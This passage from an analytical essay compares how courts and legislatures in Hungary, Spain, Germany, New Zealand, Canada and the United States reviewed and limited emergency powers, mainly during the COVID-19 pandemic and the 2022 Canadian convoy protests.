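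Ordinary courts were more willing to rule against the state. Budapest and other cities, many of them led by the opposition, sued over a "solidarity contribution" that took money from richer municipalities for the national budget. According to JURIST's *HRW criticizes Hungary termination of court cases on municipal tax*, courts repeatedly held that they could hear these cases, and the Curia, Hungary's highest court, upheld one of the rulings in November 2025. On 3 February 2026 the government terminated the pending lawsuits by emergency decree.

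From 1 January 2026, a new safeguard required the government to win an additional two-thirds vote in Parliament before its decrees could override Acts of Parliament. Parliament could give this permission for six months at a time and for all subjects at once. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called the safeguard largely illusory, because the same majority supplied the vote.

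The committee had proposed in 2023 that Parliament approve each decree individually, that extensions last no more than 90 days, and that the Constitutional Court have a short deadline to rule. It has since proposed requiring a four-fifths vote of Parliament to elect a constitutional judge. Only this last proposal deals directly with the two-thirds majority, and it would fail if a governing party won four-fifths of the seats. Of the others, the court deadline looks the most useful, since the government could not have avoided a ruling by letting a decree expire.

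### The end of the state of danger

In October 2025 Parliament extended the state of danger until May 2026, past the next general election. A co-chair of the Helsinki Committee warned in Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) that decrees could change election rules, though not the date of the vote, but said he did not expect drastic measures. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán, who had governed for 16 years.

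Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger to 31 May. At least 160 emergency decrees were still in force, and all would lapse at once if the state of danger ended. According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), the outgoing government chose not to extend it. The new Parliament therefore voted at its first sitting, on 9 May, to turn emergency decrees into statute. The state of danger ended on 13 May, and the new Act took effect the next day.

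The Act kept a subsidized fuel price, a cap on profit margins and a pause on loan repayments for some farmers. Deloitte's *Emergency decrees* notes that Parliament kept some of the rules temporarily and others as part of ordinary law. Orbán's majority had done much the same in June 2020. An Act is easier to defend than a decree, since Parliament has voted on its contents, but members who pass the rules from 160 decrees at their first sitting cannot have examined them closely. The episode shows a less obvious harm of long emergencies, since by 2026 so much ordinary regulation depended on the state of danger that even its opponents could not safely end it overnight.

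Hungary's separate "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which is based on an ordinary statute and has been in place for about a decade, continued after the change of government. Magyar's government extended it until 31 December 2026, and Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions for it did not exist. In November the European Commission acknowledged that the decree regime had ended but found other reforms incomplete, including anti-corruption measures, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

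## Emergency measures judged in court: Spain, New Zealand and Canada

Courts in Spain, New Zealand and Canada each found that the government had acted unlawfully in some respect, although every measure they examined had ended before they gave judgment. Hungary's Constitutional Court declined to rule on several emergency decrees because they had already expired. Germany's Constitutional Court also ruled after the measures had ended, but it upheld them.

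| Measure | In force | Ruling | Time from start to ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain: home confinement under the first state of alarm | 14 March to 21 June 2020, easing from May | 14 July 2021 | 16 months | Court annulled the main provisions |
| Spain: six-month extension of a later state of alarm | 9 November 2020 to 9 May 2021 | 27 October 2021 | Over 11 months | Court annulled the extension |
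| New Zealand: stay-home instruction without a legal order | 26 March to 3 April 2020 | 19 August 2020 | Almost 5 months | Declaration that it was unlawful |
| Germany: federal lockdown rules | 23 April to 30 June 2021 | 19 November 2021 | 7 months | Upheld |
| Canada: public order emergency | 14 to 23 February 2022 | 23 January 2024 | 23 months | Held unlawful; further appeal pending |

A court that rules after a measure has ended cannot free anyone from it, but it can still cancel punishments, set limits for the next government, or put on record that officials broke the law. Spain's Constitutional Court gave another reason to review lapsed measures in its judgment on home confinement, because refusing to do so would give those in power a kind of immunity from the constitution (Tribunal Constitucional, 2021).

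### Alarm and exception in Spain

Article 116 of the Spanish constitution provides for three emergency regimes: alarm, exception and siege. The government can declare a state of alarm on its own authority and inform Congress, the lower house of parliament, afterwards. The alarm lasts up to 15 days, and only Congress can authorize an extension. A state of exception needs Congress's approval before it begins and can last up to 30 days, with one extension of the same length. The government may limit fundamental rights under a state of alarm, but it may suspend some of them only under exception or siege.

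A 1981 law lists epidemics among the grounds for a state of alarm and reserves the state of exception for a grave breakdown in public order, public services or democratic institutions. When COVID-19 arrived, Pedro Sánchez's government therefore declared a state of alarm. Article 7 of its decree allowed people to use streets and public spaces only for listed purposes, such as buying food, going to work, getting medical care or looking after a dependant. They generally had to go alone. The list ended with a clause permitting similar activities. Congress extended the alarm six times, by 15 days each time.

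More than 50 deputies from the right-wing party Vox challenged the decree. They accepted that the epidemic justified a state of alarm, but argued that a general confinement had suspended freedom of movement, which only a state of exception permits. The government's lawyer replied that people could still go out for a broad and open-ended list of reasons. In his view, a right is suspended only when a formal declaration replaces its normal content with special rules, so severity alone does not turn a limit into a suspension. He added that nobody knew of a milder measure that would have overcome the crisis.

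The judges asked whether the 1981 law allowed this type of measure, whether the measure suspended the right or only limited it, and, if it was only a limit, whether it was proportionate. They found some basis for the measure in the 1981 law, which lets the government restrict movement at particular times and places or attach conditions to it. But they found that the confinement suspended the right. They reasoned that freedom of movement includes being in the street without having to tell the authorities why. Article 7 made staying off the street the rule and going out the exception, for everyone, in the whole country and at every hour. The authorities could ask anyone to explain their presence and punish those whose reasons did not fit the exceptions.

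The court therefore annulled three paragraphs of Article 7, as the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2021) summarized. It rejected other claims about the article, holding that the confinement did not deprive people of their physical liberty, as the English Court of Appeal had also found in Dolan. It also held that the right to demonstrate remained in force, because the decree did not ban protests and officials still needed specific reasons to prohibit one.

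The ruling passed by six votes to five. The court's president, González Rivas (2021), dissented and took the narrow majority as a sign that the judges had not settled how far a state of alarm can go. The judges found that the government had used the wrong procedure and did not consider proportionality, so the ruling left open whether the lockdown was excessive.

The majority's best argument is that if a government could call any restriction a limit, however severe, it could take away a right across the whole country without asking Congress first. The reasoning is weaker on other points. The judges accepted that the 1981 law covered the measure in the abstract, then held that the measure was too severe to count as a limit under that law, so it is unclear how much the first finding mattered. The state of exception also fits an epidemic badly, because the law places epidemics under alarm and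 the 60-day maximum may be too short. Spain began to let adults out for exercise in early May 2020, about seven weeks after the lockdown started, so 60 days might just have been enough for the strictest phase. A lockdown against a more dangerous virus could easily have to last longer.

### The six-month extension and the fines

On 25 October 2020 the Spanish government declared another national state of alarm. It imposed a night curfew, limited gatherings and travel between regions, and delegated many decisions to the regional presidents. In the spring Congress had voted on extensions every 15 days, but on 29 October it authorized a single six-month extension, which ran until 9 May 2021 according to the state gazette (BOE, 2020).

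Vox challenged that too, and in *Sentencia 183/2021* (2021) the Tribunal Constitucional annulled the length of the extension and the delegation to the regions but left the curfew in place. The majority objected that Congress had given no express reason for choosing six months. Conde-Pumpido (2021) dissented, rejecting that criticism and considering the extension constitutional. The constitution gives his view some support, since it limits the government's initial declaration to 15 days but sets no maximum for an extension.

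The majority's view still seems the better one. When Congress agreed to the six months, it could not know which restrictions the regional presidents would choose or how the epidemic would develop. Sánchez had promised to appear before Congress every two months, but deputies would have had no scheduled vote on whether to continue the state of alarm. Hungary's parliament extended its state of danger by up to 180 days at a time, almost exactly the period that the Spanish judges considered too long in these conditions. In October 2021 the Spanish court also held that Congress's governing board had violated deputies' rights by freezing parliamentary deadlines early in the first state of alarm.

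The July ruling had its most tangible effect on fines, more than a million of which police had proposed during the first state of alarm. The court generally refused to reopen final judgments and settled administrative decisions, and said that the ruling did not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. But it allowed penalties to be reopened, because Spanish law lets people benefit when a court strikes down the rule they were punished under. The government then began to withdraw the fines and refund those already paid.

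It is less clear how the October ruling affects fines. MiraCorredor, a local news site citing El Confidencial, reported that the government would also have to refund fines from the second national alarm. But anyone fined for breaking the curfew had broken a rule that the judges did not condemn, and the court left disputes over individual acts to the ordinary courts.

Neither ruling lifted a restriction while it was in force, but both bind future governments. A Spanish government must now get Congress's approval before confining the whole population at home again, and Congress cannot approve six months of unspecified measures. The effect on preparedness is more doubtful. After the alarm ended in May 2021, regional governments relied on ordinary health law and asked judges to approve restrictions on whole populations. In June 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down that procedure too, ruling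 that judges should not share in making general rules. The rulings had clarified what emergency law forbade, but Parliament had still not passed a law suited to an epidemic.

### Germany's automatic lockdown

Germany's parliament avoided this problem by writing the restrictions into a statute. Under the "emergency brake" of April 2021, a night curfew and limits on private meetings applied automatically wherever a district recorded more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week on three consecutive days. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. The rules expired on 30 June. In November the Constitutional Court held that they interfered seriously with fundamental rights but were justified, because the legislature had acted on a reasonable assessment of uncertain evidence. The judges did not have to decide whether an official had exceeded a delegated power, which had been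 the main dispute in England and New Zealand. But because the restrictions applied automatically, there was no local order for people to challenge in a local administrative court, and their main route was a complaint to the Constitutional Court. That court refused to suspend the curfew in May and gave its full decision almost five months after the rules had expired. The ruling left later parliaments considerable room to impose similar rules.

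### New Zealand's nine days

On 23 March 2020 New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a lockdown from 11.59 pm on 25 March. She told people to stay at home and to see only their own household, which officials called a "bubble". The legal power to require this belonged to the Director-General of Health, Ashley Bloomfield, under section 70 of the Health Act 1956. On 25 March he ordered most premises to close and banned gatherings in outdoor places of recreation. He did not order people to stay at home until 3 April, so for nine days the central rule of the lockdown had no legal force.

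Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer who had drafted legislation, asked the High Court of New Zealand to review the lockdown. He conceded that the restrictions were justified and disputed only their legal basis. Three judges heard the case in late July and later ruled against the government on the nine days in *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (2020).

The government's lawyers argued that ministers and officials had only given guidance, which people chose to follow. The judges replied that the announcements had left an overwhelming impression of legal compulsion, and that they themselves had understood the announcements that way at the time. The lawyers also argued that nobody's rights were limited until the police tried to enforce the instruction. The judges answered that if a government forbade people to go to church, the ban would limit religious freedom at once, before the police arrested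 anyone.

The most technical defence was that the announcements were themselves a legal requirement, since section 70 does not say that an order must be in writing. But the power belonged to Bloomfield, not the prime minister. At his press conferences he had "strongly" urged people to comply and described the move to lockdown as a decision for the government. He did not think he had ordered anyone to stay at home. The judges held that an official who uses a power backed by criminal penalties must do so unequivocally and in precise terms, not by implication or after the event.

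Borrowdale lost on everything else. He argued that section 70 allowed officials to isolate particular people or places but not a whole country. The judges read the section broadly, in the light of its history and purpose, and upheld all three of Bloomfield's orders. They also rejected his claim that Bloomfield had unlawfully let other officials decide which businesses were essential, because Bloomfield had set the definition and the officials had only applied it. The Court of Appeal dismissed Borrowdale's appeal in 2021. As in the Dolan case, an older statute on infectious disease was wide enough to allow a national lockdown when it was used properly.

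The judges found the question of a remedy "finely balanced". The government's lawyers called the dispute academic because the instruction had ended and Parliament had since passed a new law. They cited the English High Court's refusal to hear Simon Dolan. The New Zealand judges did not find that decision helpful, because Dolan had asked the court to quash regulations that no longer existed, while Borrowdale wanted a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position. They declared that the stay-home requirement was "necessary, reasonable and proportionate" but contrary to the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act because no law had imposed it.

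The declaration had almost no immediate effect. During the nine days, police had laid 15 charges under the Health Act and ten under civil defence legislation, and the judges did not know whether any of the Health Act charges concerned the stay-home instruction. The Attorney-General, David Parker, said that none of the 15 Health Act charges was affected and that he did not plan to legislate to validate the instruction retrospectively, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The government also pointed out that Bloomfield could have made the order nine days earlier by signing it.

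That was true, but the ruling still matters because it answers part of Alison Young's worry about official advice that escapes the courts. When ministers present an instruction as compulsory and mention enforcement, a court can treat the announcement itself as a limit on rights and ask which law supports it. Dolan's case produced no such declaration about England's own three-day gap.

### The Act of May 2020

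New Zealand's Parliament replaced the disputed powers while Borrowdale's case was under way. It passed the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act on 13 May 2020, three months before the judgment. The Act moved the main power to make national orders from the Director-General to the health minister, who had to consider the Director-General's advice and consult other ministers, including the prime minister. The minister also had to be satisfied that any limits on rights were justified. An order could require people to stay at home, keep their distance or close premises.

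The Act gave the House of Representatives more control than the Health Act had. An order lapsed if the House did not approve it within a set period. The Act itself would lapse after two years, or sooner if the House did not vote every 90 days to keep it. Parliament later extended the two-year limit, and the Act lasted with reduced powers until November 2024.

Parliament passed the Act under urgency in two days, without the committee hearings that a New Zealand bill normally receives. The haste was hard to excuse, because the government had had almost two months since the start of the lockdown to prepare a bill, and new cases had almost stopped. The Act also covered only COVID-19, so it provided no powers for an outbreak of another disease. But it did give later lockdowns a much firmer legal basis. Auckland was back under restrictions when the High Court ruled in August, and the government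 said in a statement published that day by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, that the current orders rested on the new Act and were unaffected. The judgment therefore did not change the rules in force. Judging whether those rules were good policy fell to the country's later Royal Commission.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's federal government did not use its emergency statute against the virus. The provinces, which run most health services, had their own emergency laws, and their premiers opposed a federal emergency when Ottawa consulted them in April 2020. The federal government used the statute two years later against people protesting pandemic rules.

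Canada's Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, under which governments had detained people without trial in both world wars and during a terrorist crisis in Quebec in 1970. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) lists the Act's conditions for a national emergency. The situation must be urgent, critical and temporary, and must seriously endanger the lives, health or safety of Canadians. It must also exceed a province's capacity or authority to deal with it, and be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

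The government relied on a type of national emergency called a public order emergency, which must also arise from "threats to the security of Canada". The Act takes its definition of that phrase from the statute governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The relevant part covers activities that involve the threat or use of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose.

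The Act also provides for checks once the cabinet has declared an emergency:

- The government must put the declaration to both Houses of Parliament within seven sitting days, and either House can end the emergency by voting against it.
- A public order emergency expires after 30 days unless the government extends it and Parliament agrees.
- A parliamentary committee reviews how the government uses its powers.
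- Within 60 days of the end of the emergency the government must set up an inquiry, which has to report to Parliament within 360 days of that end.

In late January 2022, truck drivers and others opposed to vaccination rules and other COVID-19 restrictions drove to Ottawa and blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks. Others blocked crossings to the United States, including those at Windsor, Ontario, and Coutts, Alberta. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency. It prohibited certain public assemblies, secured particular places, banned support for participants and ordered banks to freeze the assets of people involved. Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal* (2026) reports that the banks could do this without a court order.

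The House of Commons approved the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Trudeau revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating. The emergency lasted nine days, so it never reached the 30-day limit. The Act did far better than Hungary's law at ending emergency powers, though police had by then cleared the protesters from Ottawa and the government had little reason to continue.

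### The commission and the judges

Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, led the compulsory inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission. It heard public testimony from the prime minister, senior ministers, police chiefs and protest organizers, and reported in February 2023. Rouleau concluded that the government had met the very high legal threshold. He said he reached this conclusion reluctantly and that reasonable people could reach a different one. The causes he cited included problems with policing and with coordination between levels of government, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*.

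Eleven months later, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed with him in a case brought against the declaration by civil liberties groups and people whose accounts the banks had frozen. Mosley ruled that there "was no national emergency justifying the invocation", and that the government's decision lacked the justification, transparency and intelligibility that Canadian law expects of a reasonable decision. He also found violations of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

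Mosley and Rouleau differed mainly over the phrase "threats to the security of Canada". CSIS had advised that the protests did not meet the definition in its statute. Rouleau accepted that ministers could reach their own view, using wider information than the agency had. Mosley agreed that the decision belonged to ministers but held that they had to apply the definition as Parliament wrote it. He found that economic damage, however severe, did not meet the definition's requirement of serious violence.

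They also disagreed about whether ordinary law was enough. Police had reopened the bridge at Windsor the day before the declaration, and they dealt with the blockade at Coutts without the new powers. Mosley thought this showed that existing laws were working outside Ottawa. He also thought a government cannot declare a national emergency just because it would be convenient.

Rouleau had a fuller picture of events because he had questioned the people who made the decisions. But he and Mosley disagreed largely about a question of law, which a court, not a commission, has the authority to settle. Rouleau also recommended that Parliament remove the CSIS definition from the Emergencies Act. This slightly supports Mosley's view, since a definition that clearly covered the blockades would not have needed to be replaced.

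On 16 January 2026 three judges unanimously dismissed the government's appeal, finding its use of the Act "unreasonable and ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal authority (Federal Court of Appeal, 2026, summary). The judges stressed that Parliament had defined the terms narrowly to prevent the abuses of the War Measures Act. They found that the regulations violated freedom of expression by criminalising protesters whether or not they were breaching the peace. They accepted that the government had a pressing reason for its financial order, but found that it had carried the order out in a confused way. The order violated the protection against unreasonable searches because banks had to disclose the property of people they had "reason to believe" were involved, with no warrant and no set procedure.

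Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) observes that courts in the common law tradition have usually deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists. Lord Atkin's 1941 opinion against detaining people on a British minister's word alone is the famous exception, but it was a dissent. Lawfare presented the Canadian decision as a departure from a general trend towards governing through emergency powers.

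### The Supreme Court appeal

The government, by then led by Mark Carney, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The court agreed on 22 October 2026, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*, and gave no reasons, as is its practice. It will also hear cross-appeals from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation, two of the groups that brought the original challenges.

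The government's main complaint is that the lower courts judged its decision in hindsight. In its submission, quoted in Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026), it argued that judges should ask only whether ministers acted reasonably on the information they had. It said the lower courts had instead decided for themselves whether an emergency existed, and that this would hamper governments in future crises.

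Mosley's decision partly supports this argument. He wrote that he might have agreed with the ministers had he been at the table with them, and he acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and a fuller record. The Federal Court of Appeal is harder to criticize on this ground because it said it had considered the record the government had when it acted. The finding on the meaning of "threats to the security of Canada" also depends little on hindsight, since ministers had both the definition and the advice from CSIS in February 2022.

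The Canadian rulings have so far constrained nobody directly. Banks had released most of the frozen accounts within days of the emergency's end, two years before Mosley's judgment. In *Trudeau's ultimate overreach*, Eyre writes on behalf of the Canadian Constitution Foundation that none of those responsible will face sanctions, and that nobody has formally accounted for what happened to the people on a list of supposed sympathizers that circulated among financial firms. She hopes that a Supreme Court judgment would make politicians "think twice". The hope is reasonable, though she has an interest in expressing it. Any such effect would be hard to confirm, because governments had not used the Act for more than thirty years before 2022.

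Rouleau's compulsory inquiry reported within a year of the emergency, whereas the litigation will have lasted at least five years if the Supreme Court rules in 2027. If that court upholds the lower courts, a future cabinet will need evidence of serious violence and proof that ordinary law is inadequate before it declares a public order emergency. Ministers might then avoid the Act in a real crisis, as British ministers avoided the Civil Contingencies Act in 2020, and use statutes with fewer safeguards. If the Supreme Court sides with the government, the conditions that Parliament wrote in 1988 will remain, but ministers will have much more freedom to decide whether they have met them.

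## Old statutes and new limits in the United States

The US Supreme Court blocked two federal COVID-19 measures while they were still in force, whereas the Spanish, New Zealand and Canadian measures had all ended before a court ruled on them. One was an eviction ban imposed by the CDC, the federal disease control agency. The other was a rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. The agencies had relied on statutes from 1944 and 1970, but the Court held that Congress had not given them that much power.

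American public health law is mostly state law. The states have a general power to protect their residents' health, while a federal agency has only the authority that Congress grants it. The lockdowns therefore came from governors and state health officials, starting with California's on 19 March 2020.

### The federal instruments

The secretary of health and human services can declare a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act without a request from a state. The declaration mostly releases money and relaxes rules. According to *Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations*, it lets the secretary make grants, sign contracts, provide temporary staff and change the rules on telemedicine. It does not give anyone the power to close businesses. Each declaration lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it without a vote in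 Congress. Alex Azar declared the COVID-19 emergency on 31 January 2020, the day after WHO declared an international emergency, and backdated it to 27 January.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare a national emergency, a term the Act does not define, and so gain access to emergency powers in more than a hundred provisions of other statutes. He must specify which powers he is using. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. President Trump's declaration of 13 March 2020 mainly let the health secretary, Alex Azar, waive some of the conditions that hospitals must meet to be paid by the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

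The first sentence of Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 authorizes regulations that officials judge necessary to stop a communicable disease from entering the country or spreading between states. The second lets them carry out these regulations through inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, and "other measures". The CDC now holds this power, which has no time limit and needs no emergency declaration. Before 2020, officials had mostly used it to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that spread disease, such as small turtles carrying salmonella.

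### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020, Congress banned some evictions for 120 days in housing with federal aid or federally backed loans. It did not renew the ban when it expired in July. In September the CDC imposed a broader ban under section 361, which covered rented homes across the country and threatened landlords with fines of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. The agency reasoned that evicted tenants move, often into crowded places, and take the virus with them.

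Congress extended the CDC's eviction ban by a month, and the agency then extended it three times, to the end of July 2021. Landlords' associations and property managers from Alabama and Georgia sued. In May 2021 a federal judge in Washington held that the CDC had no authority to impose the ban, but she suspended her judgment while the government appealed. In June the Supreme Court left the ban in place by one vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the ban unlawful but wanted it to end in an orderly way a few weeks later. He warned that any further extension would need a new law. The ban expired on 31 July, and three days later the CDC imposed a nearly identical one, limited to counties with high transmission.

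Six Supreme Court justices ended the eviction moratorium on 26 August in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs* (2021). They read the second sentence of section 361 as showing that the first allowed measures that find, isolate or destroy the disease itself. Evictions affect the spread of disease between states much less directly, because only some evicted tenants would move to another state, and only some of those would be infected.

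The majority added that even if the text had been ambiguous, Congress must "speak clearly" when it gives an agency power of vast economic and political significance. The ban covered at least 80 per cent of the country, including 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. It also intruded on landlord-tenant law, which belongs to the states. The justices asked whether the government's reading would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries to the sick, or free computers for people working from home. The government had identified no limit except the agency's own view of what was necessary.

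Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the second sentence added to the CDC's powers rather than narrowing them. He quoted a drafter who had told Congress in 1944 that the sentence was meant to authorize inspections and other steps in enforcing quarantine. He also pointed out that health officials had forbidden landlords to remove sick tenants during the influenza epidemic of 1920, and that the Act plainly allows quarantine, which restricts people more than a delayed eviction does. Congress had also referred to section 361 when it extended the ban.

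Breyer's argument about quarantine is the stronger one, since it would be odd for Congress to let the CDC confine people but not keep them housed. But his reading left the agency as the only judge of its own power. The timing also hurt the government, because Kavanaugh had given Congress a month's warning, Congress had not acted, and the CDC went ahead anyway.

### The vaccine-or-test rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, normally has to consult the public before it makes a rule. It can skip this step and issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or "new hazards" and the standard is necessary to protect them. Such a standard lasts six months. OSHA had used the power nine times before COVID-19. Opponents challenged six of those standards in court, and only one of the six survived in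 full.

On 5 November 2021 OSHA published a standard that required workers at almost all employers with at least 100 staff to be vaccinated or to take a weekly test and wear a mask. It applied to about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. Businesses, trade groups and 27 states opposed it, and the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three on 13 January 2022.

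In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the Supreme Court's majority again required clear authorization from Congress. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers dangers at work, and the majority held that COVID-19 was not an occupational hazard in most jobs because people also caught it at home, at school and at sporting events. It also distinguished vaccination from ordinary safety rules, since a worker cannot undo a vaccination at the end of the day. The majority accepted that OSHA could regulate laboratories that handle the virus or especially crowded workplaces, but the agency's standard treated most lifeguards the same way as medics.

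The dissenters answered that the virus spread easily indoors and that workers have little control over who is near them. The words "new hazards" fit COVID-19 well, and the Act does not say that a hazard must be unique to work. The majority's stronger argument was that the standard was too broad. President Biden had announced it in September as part of a plan to vaccinate more Americans, and it covered companies according to their size, which is a poor guide to the risk their workers face. A standard for meatpacking plants and similar workplaces would probably have survived.

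The Court did not reject all vaccination rules. On the same day, it upheld by five votes to four a requirement that staff at health facilities that take federal money be vaccinated (Somin, 2022, *A Major Question of Power*). According to NAAG's *Biden v. Missouri*, the statute gave the health secretary general authority to make the rules needed to run Medicare and Medicaid. Setting conditions for hospitals that those programmes pay was much closer to the secretary's usual work.

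### The demand for clear words

Lawyers call the demand for clear authorization the major questions doctrine. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a concurring opinion in the OSHA case, defended it as a way to stop agencies from finding enormous powers in old and vague provisions. If judges enforced such limits only in calm times, he wrote, "declarations of emergencies would never end". The rule also makes members of Congress vote on unpopular measures they might prefer to leave to an agency.

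If Congress must clearly name each major measure, it will omit those nobody has thought of, and officials will have to wait for a new law in the middle of a crisis. This is a serious drawback, but it mattered little in either case. The CDC acted six months after the pandemic reached the United States in force, and OSHA acted after about twenty months. Congress had passed several COVID-19 laws by then, and in December 2021 the Senate voted to disapprove the OSHA standard. The doctrine would be much harder to defend if it blocked an agency acting in the first two weeks of a crisis, and neither opinion makes an exception for that case.

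English and New Zealand judges had read their infectious disease statutes broadly enough to cover a national lockdown. But a lockdown keeps people apart, which controls disease more directly than a ban on evictions does. The English power was also much newer than the American one.

The rulings had effects beyond the two measures. In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask requirement for planes, trains and buses. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* notes that the Supreme Court has since applied the doctrine to other subjects, including environmental law. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, worked with Wendy Parmet and David Jiang to study the reasoning of judges who ruled against COVID-19 measures. In Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), she warned that a decision against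 requiring COVID-19 vaccines could later weaken the rules on childhood vaccination.

### Expulsions under Title 42

The Supreme Court never decided whether the federal government's longest-lasting health restriction, popularly known as "Title 42", was lawful. The policy was based on Section 362 of the 1944 Act, which lets health officials suspend the entry of people from places where a communicable disease creates a serious danger to the United States. Its name comes from the title of the US Code that contains the section.

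On 20 March 2020 the CDC ordered the expulsion of migrants who reached the land borders without valid documents. Border agents could send them back within hours, without the chance to claim asylum that immigration law normally gives. American citizens and permanent residents were exempt. The agency said the virus would otherwise spread in crowded border stations. The Associated Press reported that October that CDC experts had refused to support the order because they saw no valid public health reason for it, and that Vice President Mike Pence had told the agency's director to issue it anyway.

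The policy lasted more than three years, until 11 May 2023, and agents carried out about 2.8 million expulsions. The number of people expelled was smaller because agents expelled some migrants several times. Unlike formal deportation, expulsion carried no legal penalty, so many tried again. The Biden administration exempted children travelling alone but kept the policy for most adults.

In April 2022 the CDC decided that the order was no longer necessary and planned to end it on 23 May. A group of mostly Republican-led states sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana ordered the CDC to continue the expulsions because it had not consulted the public before deciding to end them. The CDC had also started the expulsions without consultation, under an emergency exception, but the lack of an emergency by 2022 made the order harder to end.

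In November another judge, in Washington, held that the policy itself was unlawful. In December the Supreme Court kept it in force at the request of states that feared a rise in migration. By then their interest in the policy had little to do with the virus. Gorsuch dissented, observing that the border crisis was not a COVID crisis.

The original order had a plausible basis, since border stations were crowded and there was no vaccine. By late 2022 the United States was admitting vaccinated foreigners and had dropped testing for air passengers, so it is hard to see the same order as disease control. Section 362 allowed the order to continue because it leaves the length of a suspension to officials' judgement. The CDC's Ebola order of 2026 takes its title from the wording of the same section.

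### Governors in Wisconsin and Michigan

*Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* (Boucek, Greenberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that every state has an emergency management act. Typically the governor declares an emergency and can then restrict movement, direct state staff and suspend statutes. Many legislatures can end the emergency only as a whole, and some cannot end it at all.

In April 2020 Andrea Palm, the head of Wisconsin's health department, ordered residents to stay at home until 26 May. She relied on a statute that allows the department to take "all emergency measures necessary" against communicable diseases. The Republican legislature sued her directly in the state's Supreme Court, which ruled for the legislature by four votes to three on 13 May, in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*.

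The majority held that an order binding everyone in the state was a rule, and that Palm had to follow the procedure for making emergency rules, which would have let a legislative committee suspend the order. It also held that she had exceeded her statutory powers by confining people to their homes, forbidding travel and closing businesses. Brian Hagedorn, one of the court's conservatives, dissented. He thought the legislature had given the department these powers and could amend the statute if it regretted doing so.

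The court ruled within four weeks of the order, much faster than the courts in England or Spain, but it gave the state no time to prepare a replacement. Bars opened that evening, and only some cities and counties issued their own orders. The court could have required officials to follow the proper procedure and left the order in force for a week or two while they did so.

A public health emergency in Wisconsin lasts 60 days unless the legislature extends it. Governor Tony Evers had declared one after another over COVID-19, and in March 2021 the state supreme court held, again by four to three, that he could not use repeated declarations to avoid the limit. Hungary's government had used the same tactic that winter.

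Michigan had two emergency statutes. The newer one, from 1976, required the legislature's consent to continue an emergency beyond 28 days. The older one, passed in 1945 after a deadly riot in Detroit, had no time limit. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency at the end of April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under the 1945 law. She also ended the emergency under the 1976 law and immediately declared a new one under the same law.

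On 2 October 2020 all seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court agreed that the governor had no power under the 1976 law after 30 April. They also struck down the 1945 law, by four to three. That law let the governor make any "reasonable" order she considered "necessary" to protect life and property, for as long as she liked, and the majority held that this gave her the legislature's power. The dissenters thought the standards were no vaguer than many that courts had accepted.

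The Michigan ruling had less effect than Wisconsin's because within days the state health department reissued many of the restrictions, including those on masks and gatherings, under the public health code. A state that can no longer use one broad statute may have another, though the second may also be open to challenge.

These rulings were exceptions. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* groups Pennsylvania's supreme court with those of Michigan and Wisconsin, but says that most state courts continued to read health powers broadly. Postell, who studied how several state legislatures resisted or accepted their governors' orders, thinks that courts are of limited use in checking governors and that legislatures are better placed to hold governors accountable.

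### What the legislatures changed

State legislators introduced 1,531 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023). They enacted 191 of them, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. About a third of the new laws reduced emergency authority, and only 17 expanded it. Many others regulated particular measures, such as masks or vaccination. By July 2022, 21 states had restricted emergency orders, the center reported. ChangeLab Solutions' *Consequences of COVID-Era Judicial Decisions & Public Health–Related Laws* gives a later total of at least 25 states that curbed officials' powers.

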